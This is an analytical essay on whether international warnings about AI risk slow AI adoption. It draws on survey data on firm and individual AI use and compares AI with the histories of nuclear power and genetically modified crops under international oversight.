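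Microsoft's figures give a rough idea of how much connectivity affects AI use. In early 2026, 27.5 per cent of people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in the Global South, a ratio of 1.79. But 90.1 per cent of people in the North had internet access, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing use by access gives about 31 AI users per 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South, a ratio of 1.30. Dividing instead by the share of people with basic digital skills (70.1 and 48.2 per cent) lowers the ratio to 1.23. This calculation is crude, partly because Microsoft already uses internet access to produce its estimates. Still, most of the gap seems to have causes unrelated to international warnings about AI risk, and differences in income and language could account for much of the rest.

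Comparing similar countries removes some of the problem. France and Germany are both rich, belong to the G7 and the EU, and have the same AI Act, and their citizens can hear the same UN warnings. In early 2026, 47.8 per cent of working-age people in France used AI, but only 31.1 per cent did in Germany. Membership of the forums cannot explain this gap, which is wider than the one between Britain and the United States. Within the United States, Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* finds a significant divide in use between urban and rural counties, although all Americans have the same federal government and much the same national news.

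South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the binding law most plausibly connected to a summit. AI use there rose from 30.7 per cent of working-age people in late 2025 to 37.1 per cent in the quarter when the law took effect, the largest gain among Microsoft's top 25 countries, and then to 40.6 per cent. Microsoft links the country's earlier growth to the release of GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than previous models. This doesn't show that the law was harmless, because use might have grown faster without it and the government has deferred most fines, but any deterrent effect was too small to prevent rapid growth.

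Figures for firms give a different ranking. *Where Bulgarian business really stands on AI*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, cites data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2025, 42.03 per cent of Danish firms with at least ten workers used AI, the highest share in the EU, but only 8.36 per cent of Polish ones did. Microsoft estimates that Danes and Poles of working age are almost equally likely to use AI, at 31.2 and 31.0 per cent. Fear evidently isn't keeping Polish workers from using AI, so the reason their employers lag behind must lie mostly within the firms.

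The share of EU firms using AI grew from 8.06 per cent in early 2023, before the first summit, to 13.48 per cent in 2024 and 19.95 per cent in 2025. Part of the 2025 increase arose because Eurostat widened its definition to include tools that generate images, video and audio. In Germany the share rose again, from 26 per cent in 2025 to 37 per cent in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Three years of international warnings have not stopped adoption, but they could have slowed it, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them.

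### The reasons firms give

Asking non-users why they don't use AI is more direct, though the answers depend heavily on which non-users the survey asks. Eurostat surveyed about 157,000 firms and put the question to those that had considered AI but don't use it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, takes most of the 2025 results from Eurostat's database. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) adds the figure for cost, citing Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026).

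| Reason for not using AI | Share of non-users that had considered it | Share of all firms, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 6.0% |
| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 5.9% |
| Costs too high | 38.4% | 4.3% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 17.8% | 2.0% |

The figures in the last column are much lower because only 11.1 per cent of all firms had considered AI without using it. Legal uncertainty, for example, affected 53.6 per cent of these firms, or about 6 per cent of all firms. A politician who misread the table could therefore claim that legal uncertainty holds back more than half of European firms. The AI Council itself makes a mistake in its article on Bulgaria, which describes the 11.1 per cent as every firm that had ever considered AI, even though nearly twice as many already used it.

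Even the 6 per cent figure overstates what clearer law would achieve alone, because firms could give several reasons. Since 70.3 per cent of the group lacked expertise, at most 29.7 per cent, or 3.3 per cent of all firms, can have cited legal uncertainty without also lacking expertise. The other firms that cited legal uncertainty would still have lacked expertise if the law had been clearer.

Ethical concerns are the reason closest to much of what the forums discuss, and they rank low among firms' reasons for not using AI. Markeviciute, in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports that 3.45 per cent of medium-sized firms and 3.36 per cent of large ones cited them. These appear to be shares of all firms in each size class, but the figures on expertise can be used to convert them into shares of the firms that had considered AI. Markeviciute reports that 10.51 per cent of medium-sized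 firms cited a lack of expertise, while AI World gives 69.2 per cent of those that had considered AI. About 15.2 per cent of medium-sized firms must therefore have considered AI, and about 23 per cent of those cited ethical concerns. The same calculation gives about 21 per cent for large firms.

Roughly one in five of these firms thus had ethical worries, far fewer than cited expertise, law or privacy. None of the eight reasons Markeviciute lists mentions catastrophe or loss of control. A manager who feared either would have had to choose the ethics answer or perhaps the legal one, so the survey could miss such fears. But it probably didn't miss many, because so few firms chose ethics.

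The bigger gap in Eurostat's evidence is the firms that had neither used AI nor considered it, about 69 per cent of the total. Risk warnings could have stopped their managers from even looking at it. A German survey helps because it covers non-users in general. *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026), from IAB, the research institute of Germany's employment agency, found that two-thirds of workplaces did not use AI in the second half of 2025. Of these non-users, 88 per cent saw no suitable use for it. About a third cited legal uncertainty and data protection, and similar shares cited missing knowledge, a lack of skilled staff, incompatible computer systems and inadequate data.

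About 22 per cent of all German workplaces (a third of two-thirds) had legal worries about AI, nearly four times Eurostat's 6 per cent. The surveys cover different countries and count different things, but Eurostat's figure is probably lower mainly because it left out firms that had never considered AI. The full share of firms with legal worries could therefore be higher than 6 per cent. The German figure doesn't show how many workplaces would have adopted AI without these worries, because most of them also saw no use for it.

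Some workplaces that see no use for AI may be wrong. IAB grouped workplaces by how much AI could speed up their work. Among non-users in the group with the most to gain, 85 per cent saw no use for AI, only slightly fewer than the 91 per cent in the group with the least to gain. Unfamiliarity seems a likelier explanation than fear. Even if fear had kept managers from becoming familiar with AI, a more natural answer would have been that it was too risky. The IAB researcher Christian Kagerl recommends that firms try AI on specific tasks.

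Legal and privacy worries were most common in finance and healthcare, which had strict rules long before the AI summits. The EU's general data protection law, which has applied since 2018, also predates the summits. The forums can't have created these duties, though they may have made managers more nervous about them.

Changes over time show no clear effect of international discussion of AI risk. Across the EU, the share of firms in Eurostat's group that cited legal uncertainty rose slightly, from 52.5 per cent in 2024 to 53.6 per cent in 2025. In Bulgaria it fell from 53.5 to 50.3 per cent, although firms there were subject to the same EU law and exposed to the same summit speeches. In Sweden, the share of firms that had considered AI and decided against it fell from 14.5 to 11.1 per cent as use rose by about ten percentage points, according to Statistics Sweden. Some firms that had decided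 against AI in 2024 were probably using it a year later.

The latest German data suggest that the group Eurostat questions, firms that have considered AI but do not use it, remains small. Knauth's *Befragung zu IT-Technologien* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms without AI had considered it, or about 11 per cent of all firms. Their reasons for not using it included data protection, missing information, legal doubts, incompatible equipment, high costs and ethical concerns. In Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026), the share using AI is much higher among large firms, at 73 per cent of those with 250 or more workers against 33 per cent of those with 10 to 49. Large firms have compliance departments that follow regulation, so if warnings and rules were the main obstacle, one might expect large firms to hesitate more. However,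 they can also afford specialists, which probably outweighs any such effect.

Research on other groups of firms finds a similar order of barriers. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) summarises a paper on euro-area firms that used AI little or not at all. Their most common barrier was a lack of skills, followed by concerns about data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. In Britain, the most common barrier in an Office for National Statistics survey for 2023 was difficulty in finding a use for AI, at 39 per cent, followed by cost at 21 per cent and skills at 16 per cent. That survey is old for research on AI, but its most common answer is the same as in Germany.

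Decastro and Bransden (2026) reviewed about 70 studies and interviewed 15 experts for *Making AI work for Europe*. Google, which wants more firms to use AI, paid for the work. They argue that regulatory uncertainty, "whether real or perceived", can delay adoption. Talk at international forums could add to the perceived uncertainty. For example, a dentist who has read that the world needs guardrails for AI might wrongly assume that the law already forbids her to use it for appointment letters. Clear official guidance would solve that problem at little cost, and both Kratsios and Guterres say they want clarity.

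### What regulation does to adoption

Surveys on barriers to AI adoption rely on managers' own reports. To isolate the effect of regulation, researchers need to compare firms or people who face a rule with similar ones who don't. Few such studies of AI exist, and none seems to have measured how an ordinary safety requirement affects AI use.

The best support for the fear argument comes from an experiment on American managers, reported in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb, 2022). More than a thousand managers saw different proposed regulations, assigned at random. Information about regulation made managers think that safety, privacy, bias and transparency mattered more, but it also reduced their stated intention to adopt AI. The managers planned to spend more on developing an AI strategy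 and less on training staff or buying AI software.

Managers were randomly assigned what to read, so the information almost certainly caused the difference in their answers. The result is evidence against the simplest version of the trust argument, that attention to safety makes firms keener on AI. However, the managers reported only their intentions, and the researchers did not track what they later bought. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT was released, when managers could more easily put off adopting AI. The treatment was news of possible rules rather than a warning about danger, so if the finding applies to forums, it applies best to a meeting that persuades firms that new rules are coming.

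In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before the ban. They found a significant rise in Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. The ban cut off ordinary access, but the official privacy warning did not remove demand, since some people went to extra trouble to keep using ChatGPT.

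The two studies have different findings because they cover different people. A company manager is accountable for breaches of the law and may gain little personally from a new tool. People who already rely on a chatbot lose something immediately when it becomes unavailable. Warnings are therefore more likely to delay an institution's purchase than to make an existing user stop.

### What warnings do to beliefs

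A warning about AI could change what people believe about it, which policies they support, or whether they use it, and it can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a voter who reads about AI-assisted pandemics may come to think them more likely and want AI laboratories to test their models, but still ask a chatbot for help with home repairs. Evidence that warnings change beliefs is therefore only weak evidence that they reduce the use of AI.

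The best experiments on existential-risk messages measure beliefs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The plans were registered in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

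These results support part of the fear argument. Alarming headlines do cause some alarm, and most people would learn of a UN speech from headlines. But if Kratsios's concern is adoption, the results also suggest that he is complaining about the wrong kind of risk. Most of the worry that might put people off AI comes from subjects such as bias, jobs and misinformation, and his own administration discusses several harms of this kind. The experiments did not test whether anyone used AI less afterwards. They also measured reactions soon after people saw a few headlines, and such reactions may fade within days.

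Discussion in international forums also doesn't obviously explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries. GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* (2026) reports that a Gallup-Microsoft survey released in September 2026 found a wide divide, with Americans less optimistic than people elsewhere. Yet the US government has spent nearly two years telling the public that international fears are overblown. Americans may be reacting to their own companies, news and working lives. The survey compares attitudes without varying what people hear, so it can't identify the cause. Still, if UN warnings were a major source of pessimism, it would be odd for pessimism to be greater in the country most hostile to the UN's work on AI.

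### Whether worried people use AI less

In the United States, pessimism about AI does coincide with low use, as the country ranks only 21st in use despite leading the world in AI development. But other evidence shows that people can distrust AI and use it anyway. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 per cent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. It also found that 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, so at least 36 per cent both used it regularly and wanted it regulated.

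Support for rules is thus a poor guide to whether someone uses AI. The study also found that people trust AI more in emerging economies than in advanced ones, although Microsoft finds that people use it less in the Global South. People there seem willing to use AI but less able to, which fits the figures on electricity, internet access and skills. Trust probably matters more once people have all three.

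Firms show the same mixture of worry and use. data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal, describes public caution about AI at work, especially about jobs, alongside a rise in firms' use from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20.0 per cent in 2025. In Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), a survey by a German digital industry association, 57 per cent of firms used AI, nearly three times as many as two years earlier. One firm in three saw AI as a threat to its own existence. For a business, that kind of fear may be a reason to adopt AI before its competitors do. (The 57 per cent is well above the official 37 per cent for the same year, a reminder that the choice of survey can matter more than most of the effects in dispute.)

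Some people also use AI even though their employers don't. In Bulgaria, 22.5 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before a 2025 Eurostat survey, while only 8.55 per cent of firms had adopted AI. Half of Bulgarians aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with only 8 per cent of those aged 55 to 74, a far larger difference than any warning is likely to make.

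Experiments that measure people's choices rather than their opinions have mostly studied the quality of advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them based on accuracy. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than participants who had not seen it perform, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

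So bad news about a machine can make people use it less, even when they would do better with it. This gives some support to the idea that people overreact to AI's faults. But the participants had seen errors in the same task they were about to do. A nurse can't learn from a warning about superintelligence whether a tool reads X-rays correctly. The experiment fits better with the trust argument's concern about failures and accidents, and it suggests that a reliable product would increase adoption more than optimistic speeches would. It also used simple forecasting models, and people may be more forgiving of a chatbot that writes well.

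No study appears to have tested whether the forums' own discussion changes AI use. Cuéllar and his co-authors varied information about regulation, Hoes and Gilardi varied headlines, and Dietvorst and his co-authors varied experience with a model. Evidence that a headline raises concern, combined with separate evidence that seeing mistakes puts people off, does not show that a UN warning reduces use, because the people, the message and the decision are all different.

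A small effect would also be hard to detect, so the lack of a finding does not prove that there is none. By the usual standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm), an experiment would need roughly 33,000 people in each group to detect a fall in AI use from 30 to 29 per cent. That is three times as many people as Hoes and Gilardi had in all their groups together.

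A large effect on the general public is still hard to believe. Suppose that 20 per cent of people hear a forum's warning, that it makes a tenth of them more worried, and that a tenth of the newly worried give up AI or never start. These numbers are invented but fairly generous, and they would lower use by 0.2 percentage points. Microsoft's figure for worldwide use rose by five times that in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

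The same calculation could give a very different result for officials who buy AI for hospitals or schools. In some countries, nearly all of them might hear the warning because reading UN reports is part of their job, and one official's hesitation can keep a tool from thousands of patients. The managers in the American experiment are the closest anyone has come to studying such officials, and they became more cautious, at least in their responses.

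## What nuclear power and genetically modified crops show

Nobody has measured how warnings from international forums affect the use of AI, but nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops have much longer histories. In New Delhi, Kratsios warned that AI could end up like nuclear power, which in his view could have supported a future of abundance but spent decades "abandoned and left unrealized". He did not say who had abandoned it, but he made the comparison just after complaining about fear in international forums, so his audience could easily have concluded that international caution was to blame. GM crops, which he did not mention, would have suited his argument better.

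### The agency that promotes and inspects nuclear energy

Nuclear energy has had its own international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, since 1957. Its statute requires it to try to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. To promote atomic energy, it trains scientists, shares research and helps members obtain materials, equipment and finance, with particular attention to poorer regions. It also inspects nuclear sites and accounts for their material to guard against military use.

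Under the statute, these inspections and the agency's safety standards apply only to projects that the agency assists or that governments ask it to cover. Most countries have since accepted much wider inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to a prize essay by Khoo, published by the London lawyers' association Middle Temple, the agency concluded in 2024 that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use, and that all declared nuclear material did in another 92.

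The two tasks can support each other. A country that makes reactors will sell them more readily if inspectors can check that the buyer isn't diverting fuel to a bomb. So an international body focused on the worst use of a technology may still help its ordinary use spread, which is roughly what Guterres hopes for with AI. The agency has no general power to license a power station or stop one, because national regulators decide that.

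### Why countries built fewer reactors

Construction of nuclear plants slowed sharply in North America and much of Western Europe from the mid-1970s. The usual explanations are weaker demand for electricity, rising costs, domestic regulation, accidents and public opposition, but scholars disagree about how much each mattered.

Until the oil crisis of 1973, American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double every decade, and utilities ordered reactors to match. Growth then fell to less than half that rate, and utilities started cancelling orders. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came in 1979, so it can't have caused the first cancellations.

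The effects of cost and regulation are hard to separate because regulatory delays raise costs. In a hypothetical example, a utility that borrows $1 billion at 10 per cent interest and earns nothing until its reactor opens would owe $1.6 billion after five years and $2.6 billion after ten. After the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators added to delays by ordering changes to half-finished plants. Poor management and constantly changing designs also caused delays, and people still argue over how much of the extra cost was due to safety requirements.

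Accidents and public opposition mattered more in some countries than in others. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its plants. Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open their country's only nuclear power station, which had already been built.

France belonged to the same agency as Austria and was exposed to the same international discussion, but by 1990 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. France had little oil or gas, and its state-owned utility built similar reactors in series. Membership in the agency can't explain why the two countries chose so differently.

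The IAEA's main response to Chernobyl also seems unlikely to have caused the slowdown. Khoo notes that within five months of the accident, the agency's members had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of a nuclear accident and one on helping the countries affected. Neither stops a government from building a reactor. The early notices are similar to the alerts about AI incidents that Cormann wants.

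International bodies did restrict nuclear power in at least two other ways. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed a group to control nuclear trade, and India had very limited access to foreign reactors and fuel until the group made an exception for it in 2008. The World Bank financed a nuclear plant in Italy in 1959 and no others before its board agreed in June 2025 to lift a ban on nuclear projects. Kratsios could fairly cite both cases. It's hard to say how much the bank's refusal mattered, since a standard reactor would have been too large for many poor countries' electricity grids. But both restrictions came from control over supplies or money, and speeches about danger would have had little effect without that control.

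The nuclear comparison therefore gives some support to Kratsios's claim about fear, but very little to his claim about forums. Frightened voters closed or blocked working power stations, but most of them were reacting to accidents. That fits the argument for preventing AI accidents at least as well as the argument for talking less about them.

### A treaty that allows caution without proof

GM crops carry genes that scientists have added in a laboratory. Bt crops, among the most common, contain genes from a soil bacterium and produce a protein that kills certain insects, so farmers need to spray less. American farmers began planting GM crops commercially in the mid-1990s. The science academies and other official bodies that reviewed the approved crops over the next decade found no new risks to health or the environment, but many European consumers still disliked the crops.

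The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000, regulates trade in living GM organisms such as seeds. It took effect in September 2003. Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* sets out how a country decides on an import:

1. The exporter notifies the importing country, which has 270 days to reply.
2. The country can approve the import, with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. The clock stops while it waits for information.
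3. It must give reasons unless it consents unconditionally.
4. If it misses the deadline, its silence does not count as consent.

The same article contains the precautionary clause. If scientists don't know enough to be certain how much an organism might harm biodiversity, that uncertainty "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision" to avoid or reduce the possible harm. A government can therefore refuse a seed without proof that it is dangerous. Ecolomics International's *The Biosafety Protocol* explains that this gives importing countries more room than World Trade Organization rules, which would otherwise oblige them to accept such imports.

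The clause permits refusal but doesn't require it. Egypt, for example, ratified the Protocol in 2003 and approved a GM maize for planting five years later. No AI forum has produced a comparable procedure, so GM crops are the best available test of the effect international caution can have when it has legal force.

### Paarlberg's case that outsiders kept the crops out of Africa

Robert Paarlberg, a political scientist at Wellesley College, argues in *GMO foods and crops* (2010) that African governments restricted GM crops because of outside influence, most of it European. At the time, South Africa and Burkina Faso were the only countries in sub-Saharan Africa that had released any GM crop to farmers, 15 years after the first American plantings. Paarlberg thought Africa lost much more than Europe by restricting the crops, because about 60 per cent of Africans were farmers.

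He describes five channels of influence. European governments gave Africa three times as much aid as the United States did, and used some of it to encourage strict rules. A programme run by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helped governments write their rules. Campaign groups, many based in Europe, spread alarming claims. Africa's farm exports to Europe were six times as large as those to the United States. Many African officials had studied in Europe and regarded its practices as the best.

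The UNEP programme is the clearest case of an international body shaping national policy. Most African countries developed their biosafety frameworks under it between 2001 and 2004, according to *Best practices for acceptability of GM crops field trials conclusions* (2024). Paarlberg counted 23 African governments that had finished theirs by October 2006, 21 of which chose what he calls the strongest approach, binding rules passed by parliament. Only South Africa had rules for GM crops beforehand. The programme is much better evidence of influence than similar wording in AI strategies, because its staff worked directly with the officials who wrote the rules.

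However, the number measures the legal form of the rules, not how strictly officials applied them. A parliament can pass a law that makes approval easy, and Ghana and Nigeria have both approved GM crops under such laws.

Paarlberg's explanation of how the rules blocked GM crops is more convincing. A national committee had to approve a crop before anyone could sell the seed, so the seed stayed illegal if the committee rejected it, asked for more data or did nothing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reinvigorating Genetically Modified Crops* adds that approving nothing was often the safest choice for officials, since it hid their lack of expertise and avoided criticism. The rules could therefore work as a ban even if officials were not especially afraid of the crops.

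### Zambia and the fear of losing exports

In August 2002, with about 2.5 million people hungry and a major food crisis close, Zambia began refusing American maize as food aid because some of it might be genetically modified. The UN replaced most of the maize with non-GM supplies, but hardship grew in the meantime, and in January 2003 some 6,000 people in one town looted a storehouse of American maize. Campaigners had told Zambian officials, without evidence, that GM maize might form a virus similar to HIV, and exporters feared losing sales of organic vegetables to Europe.

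This is the most disturbing example of fear keeping people from a technology they needed. The Protocol was still a year from taking effect, so it can't have supplied the legal grounds, though its precautionary approach may have influenced officials. The alarming claims came from campaign groups rather than UN bodies, and the World Food Programme, a UN agency, had been distributing the same kind of maize in Zambia since 1996. Paarlberg notes that the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) also endorsed eating GM foods that August, saying the organisation knew of no documented harm to health. The WHO head told southern African health ministers that the maize was "not likely" to present a risk, but American officials had hoped for firmer reassurance.

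The sums at stake for exporters were small. In *Are genetically modified (GM) crops a commercial risk for Africa?*, Paarlberg (2006) listed every product that a nervous buyer might suspect, including honey and meat from animals that might have eaten GM feed. Zambia exported about $5 million of these products in 2003, and 4 per cent went to Europe. Those European sales, about $200,000, were less than 0.2 per cent of the country's farm exports.

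Buyers were sometimes more nervous than this list suggests. Gruère and Sengupta (2009) report in *GM-free private standards and their effects on biosafety decision-making in developing countries* that European importers asked Kenyan tea exporters to certify that their tea was GM-free, although no GM tea existed. They found 29 cases in 21 countries in which buyers' private rules had reportedly affected decisions about GM crops, directly or indirectly. Most involved exaggerated fears. Egypt, for example, turned down a GM potato for fear of losing sales to Greece and other European countries, although the potatoes it exported were a different variety.

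The buyers seldom lobbied governments themselves. Local traders, organic growers and campaign groups did, often assuming that Europe and Japan were the only possible markets or that nobody could keep GM and ordinary crops apart. Gruère and Takeshima (2012), in *Will they stay or will they go?*, later described the trade risks as "presumed but unproven". In rich countries too, fear of losing sales abroad led American and Canadian wheat growers to oppose a GM variety. Supermarkets can set purchasing policies without a treaty, so this evidence shows more about the influence of markets than about that of international forums.

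### What happened to the crops afterwards

Since 2010, adoption has varied widely among countries that had ratified the Protocol and still depended on European aid and trade. If international caution had been the main obstacle, adoption should have stayed low in all of them. The table draws mainly on *Genetically modified crops in Africa* (Ipinyomi, Aliyu and colleagues, 2026), a review of nine countries.

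| Country | Use of GM crops | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Cotton, maize and soybeans; commercial planting since 1997 | Insects became resistant to an early maize variety |
| Sudan | Cotton since 2012; about 98% of the cotton area by 2020/21 | Limited research capacity; little beyond cotton |
| Burkina Faso | Cotton, later withdrawn | Shorter fibres, which lowered the price |
| Egypt | Maize approved in 2008, suspended in 2012 | No full biosafety law, political uncertainty, public distrust, export worries |
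| Ethiopia | Cotton approved in 2018, maize in 2025 | A strict law of 2009, later relaxed; reputation for organic exports |
| Kenya | Cotton approved in 2020, maize in 2022 | Import ban from 2012 to 2022, then lawsuits |
| Nigeria | Cotton, cowpea, maize and soybeans approved | Suspicion of foreign control over seeds |
| Ghana | Cowpea approved in 2022 | Too little certified seed and advice for farmers |
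| Uganda | Field trials only | No law that allows commercial release |

Burkina Faso is the clearest case of a GM crop being dropped because of its own shortcomings. Nearly 150,000 households grew GM cotton at its peak, according to The Conversation's *How power shaped the success story of genetically modified cotton*. Farmers liked the yields, but the fibres were shorter, and the cotton companies that had to sell them abandoned the crop. *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* (2021) goes too far in attributing all rejections of GM varieties by food-insecure countries over the previous 20 years to political preference.

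Other genetically modified crops were of limited use to African farmers from the start. Paarlberg acknowledged in 2006 that few of these farmers grew soybeans and that those who did might not be able to afford the seed. Seed companies also expected little revenue from smallholders who save seed from one year to the next. The same rules can cost much more, relative to income, in a poor country. Nigeria charged $9,360 for a field-trial application, more than four times its income per person, while Sweden's fee was about a tenth of its income per person.

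Weak government is the alternative explanation that fits the most cases. Komen, Tripathi and colleagues found in *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate* (2020) that many African countries still could not adequately design and run biosafety rules, despite years of donor support, and that domestic political opposition had slowed new laws. Uganda's parliament passed a biosafety bill, but the president repeatedly declined to sign it. The lack of such a law, rather than overregulation, has kept genetically modified crops from Ugandan farmers.

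Weak capacity doesn't entirely excuse the international bodies, though. UNEP helped to create demanding approval systems in countries that it knew had few specialists, and such systems do the most damage where officials can't operate them. Even where governments eventually approved the crops, farmers went without the benefits during the delay. Nigeria's GM cowpea, for instance, raised yields by about 20 per cent and needed much less pesticide.

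### The critics' replies

*Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden* (Ongu, Olayide and colleagues, 2023) tested Paarlberg's claim by comparing laws and interviewing researchers and regulators. It found that the African laws mostly refer to the Protocol and its parent convention rather than copying EU directives. The three African countries diverged from the EU on gene editing, which can change a plant without adding foreign genes. Kenya and Nigeria decided to treat many such plants like ordinary crops, and Ugandan officials planned to do the same, while the EU still regulated them all as GM.

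This is a good reply to the claim that Africa simply followed Europe. It is a weaker defence of international forums, because laws built on the Protocol are evidence that a treaty can shape national policy. Ongu and colleagues also report a recent case that supports Paarlberg, in which Kenya's regulator refused to release a GM cut flower that had met every safety requirement because it feared losing the European flower market.

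Ian Scoones and Dominic Glover raised a different objection to Paarlberg's book *Starved for Science* in Nature in 2009. According to the STEPS Centre's summary, *NATURE ARTICLE ON GM FROM STEPS*, they argued that biotechnology would be one part of improving African farming, and not necessarily the major one. If so, restrictions on GM crops did Africa less harm than Paarlberg suggests. Similarly, AI may not be the main thing that would improve a clinic without reliable electricity.

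Paarlberg seems right that outsiders made African rules stricter and approvals slower, especially before about 2010. His account is less convincing as an explanation of which countries use the crops today, since Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda all ratified the Protocol by 2003 but now differ in their use of them.

### Four conditions, and how far AI meets them

International caution seems to have affected the use of GM crops when one or more of these conditions held:

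- A binding treaty let governments refuse imports without proof of harm.
- Exporters depended on markets where buyers were cautious.
- Foreign donors paid for the writing of national rules.
- Sellers needed official approval before they could offer the product.

AI barely meets the first condition. By October 2026 the Council of Europe's AI convention had one of the five ratifications it needs to take effect. It will require its parties to consider whether to ban AI uses they find incompatible with human rights, but it has no procedure for countries to consent to imports.

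Export markets matter differently for AI than for GM crops. GM pollen can drift into a neighbour's field, and a few GM kernels can spoil a whole shipment, so one farmer's choice can affect another's sales. A Kenyan clinic that uses AI to read X-rays does not affect Kenya's flower exports. A Kenyan company that sells AI software in Europe has to meet European rules for that software, but it can offer a different version at home. The closest parallel to GM crops is pressure from private customers. If European banks told a call centre in Nairobi not to use AI on their customers' data, it would probably obey, and it might stop using AI for other clients as well to keep things simple.

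Donor-funded rule-writing is a closer match. UNESCO already advises governments on their readiness for AI, and many of them have as few AI specialists as they once had biosafety specialists. Unlike the UNEP frameworks for GM crops, most national AI strategies so far are meant to promote the technology. Donors are also paying for AI adoption, including the United States through its new fund at the World Bank. Judging by UNEP's programme, though, the design of the rules could still slow adoption considerably, even if nobody became more afraid of AI. This could happen if international advisers recommended that a small ministry approve every AI system before use.

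GM crops and AI differ most clearly on the last condition. A GM seed typically needs government approval before it is legal, whereas most countries allow a chatbot unless the government bans it. While officials are undecided, people can therefore use the chatbot but not the seed. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use America's leading AI platforms and that more than three-quarters of them are outside the United States. Hardly any of those users had to wait for their government to approve an import.

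People can also get around a ban on software more easily than a ban on seed. When planting GM soybeans was illegal in Brazil, farmers had to smuggle sacks of seed across the border from Argentina. When ChatGPT was blocked in Italy in 2023, people there needed only a VPN to hide their location.

AI and GM food also differ in how much their users benefit. By 2006 European regulators had approved 87 medicines made with genetic engineering, some with known side effects, while most of Europe grew no GM crops. Paarlberg's explanation is that anyone may need a medicine, but fewer than 1 per cent of Europeans stood to gain directly from the crops. Shoppers could reject GM food without noticing any loss, but people who already rely on a chatbot would notice giving it up. Vague warnings therefore probably have less effect on AI than they had on GM food.

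Governments could still require approval for AI, and this might do more damage than it did for seeds. Going by the study that the UN's Scientific Panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete would double once or twice in the Protocol's 270 days, so a ministry might finish its review after the model had become outdated. India briefly required permission for under-tested models in 2024. The American government now reviews some new models before their release, but a buyer in Ghana doesn't need a second approval from the Ghanaian government.

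Public services already work much like the rules for genetically modified seed. A hospital or school usually can't install an AI system until an official agrees to buy it, so delaying the decision keeps the system out. A nurse can use a chatbot on her own phone in the meantime, but it won't have access to her patients' records or scans.
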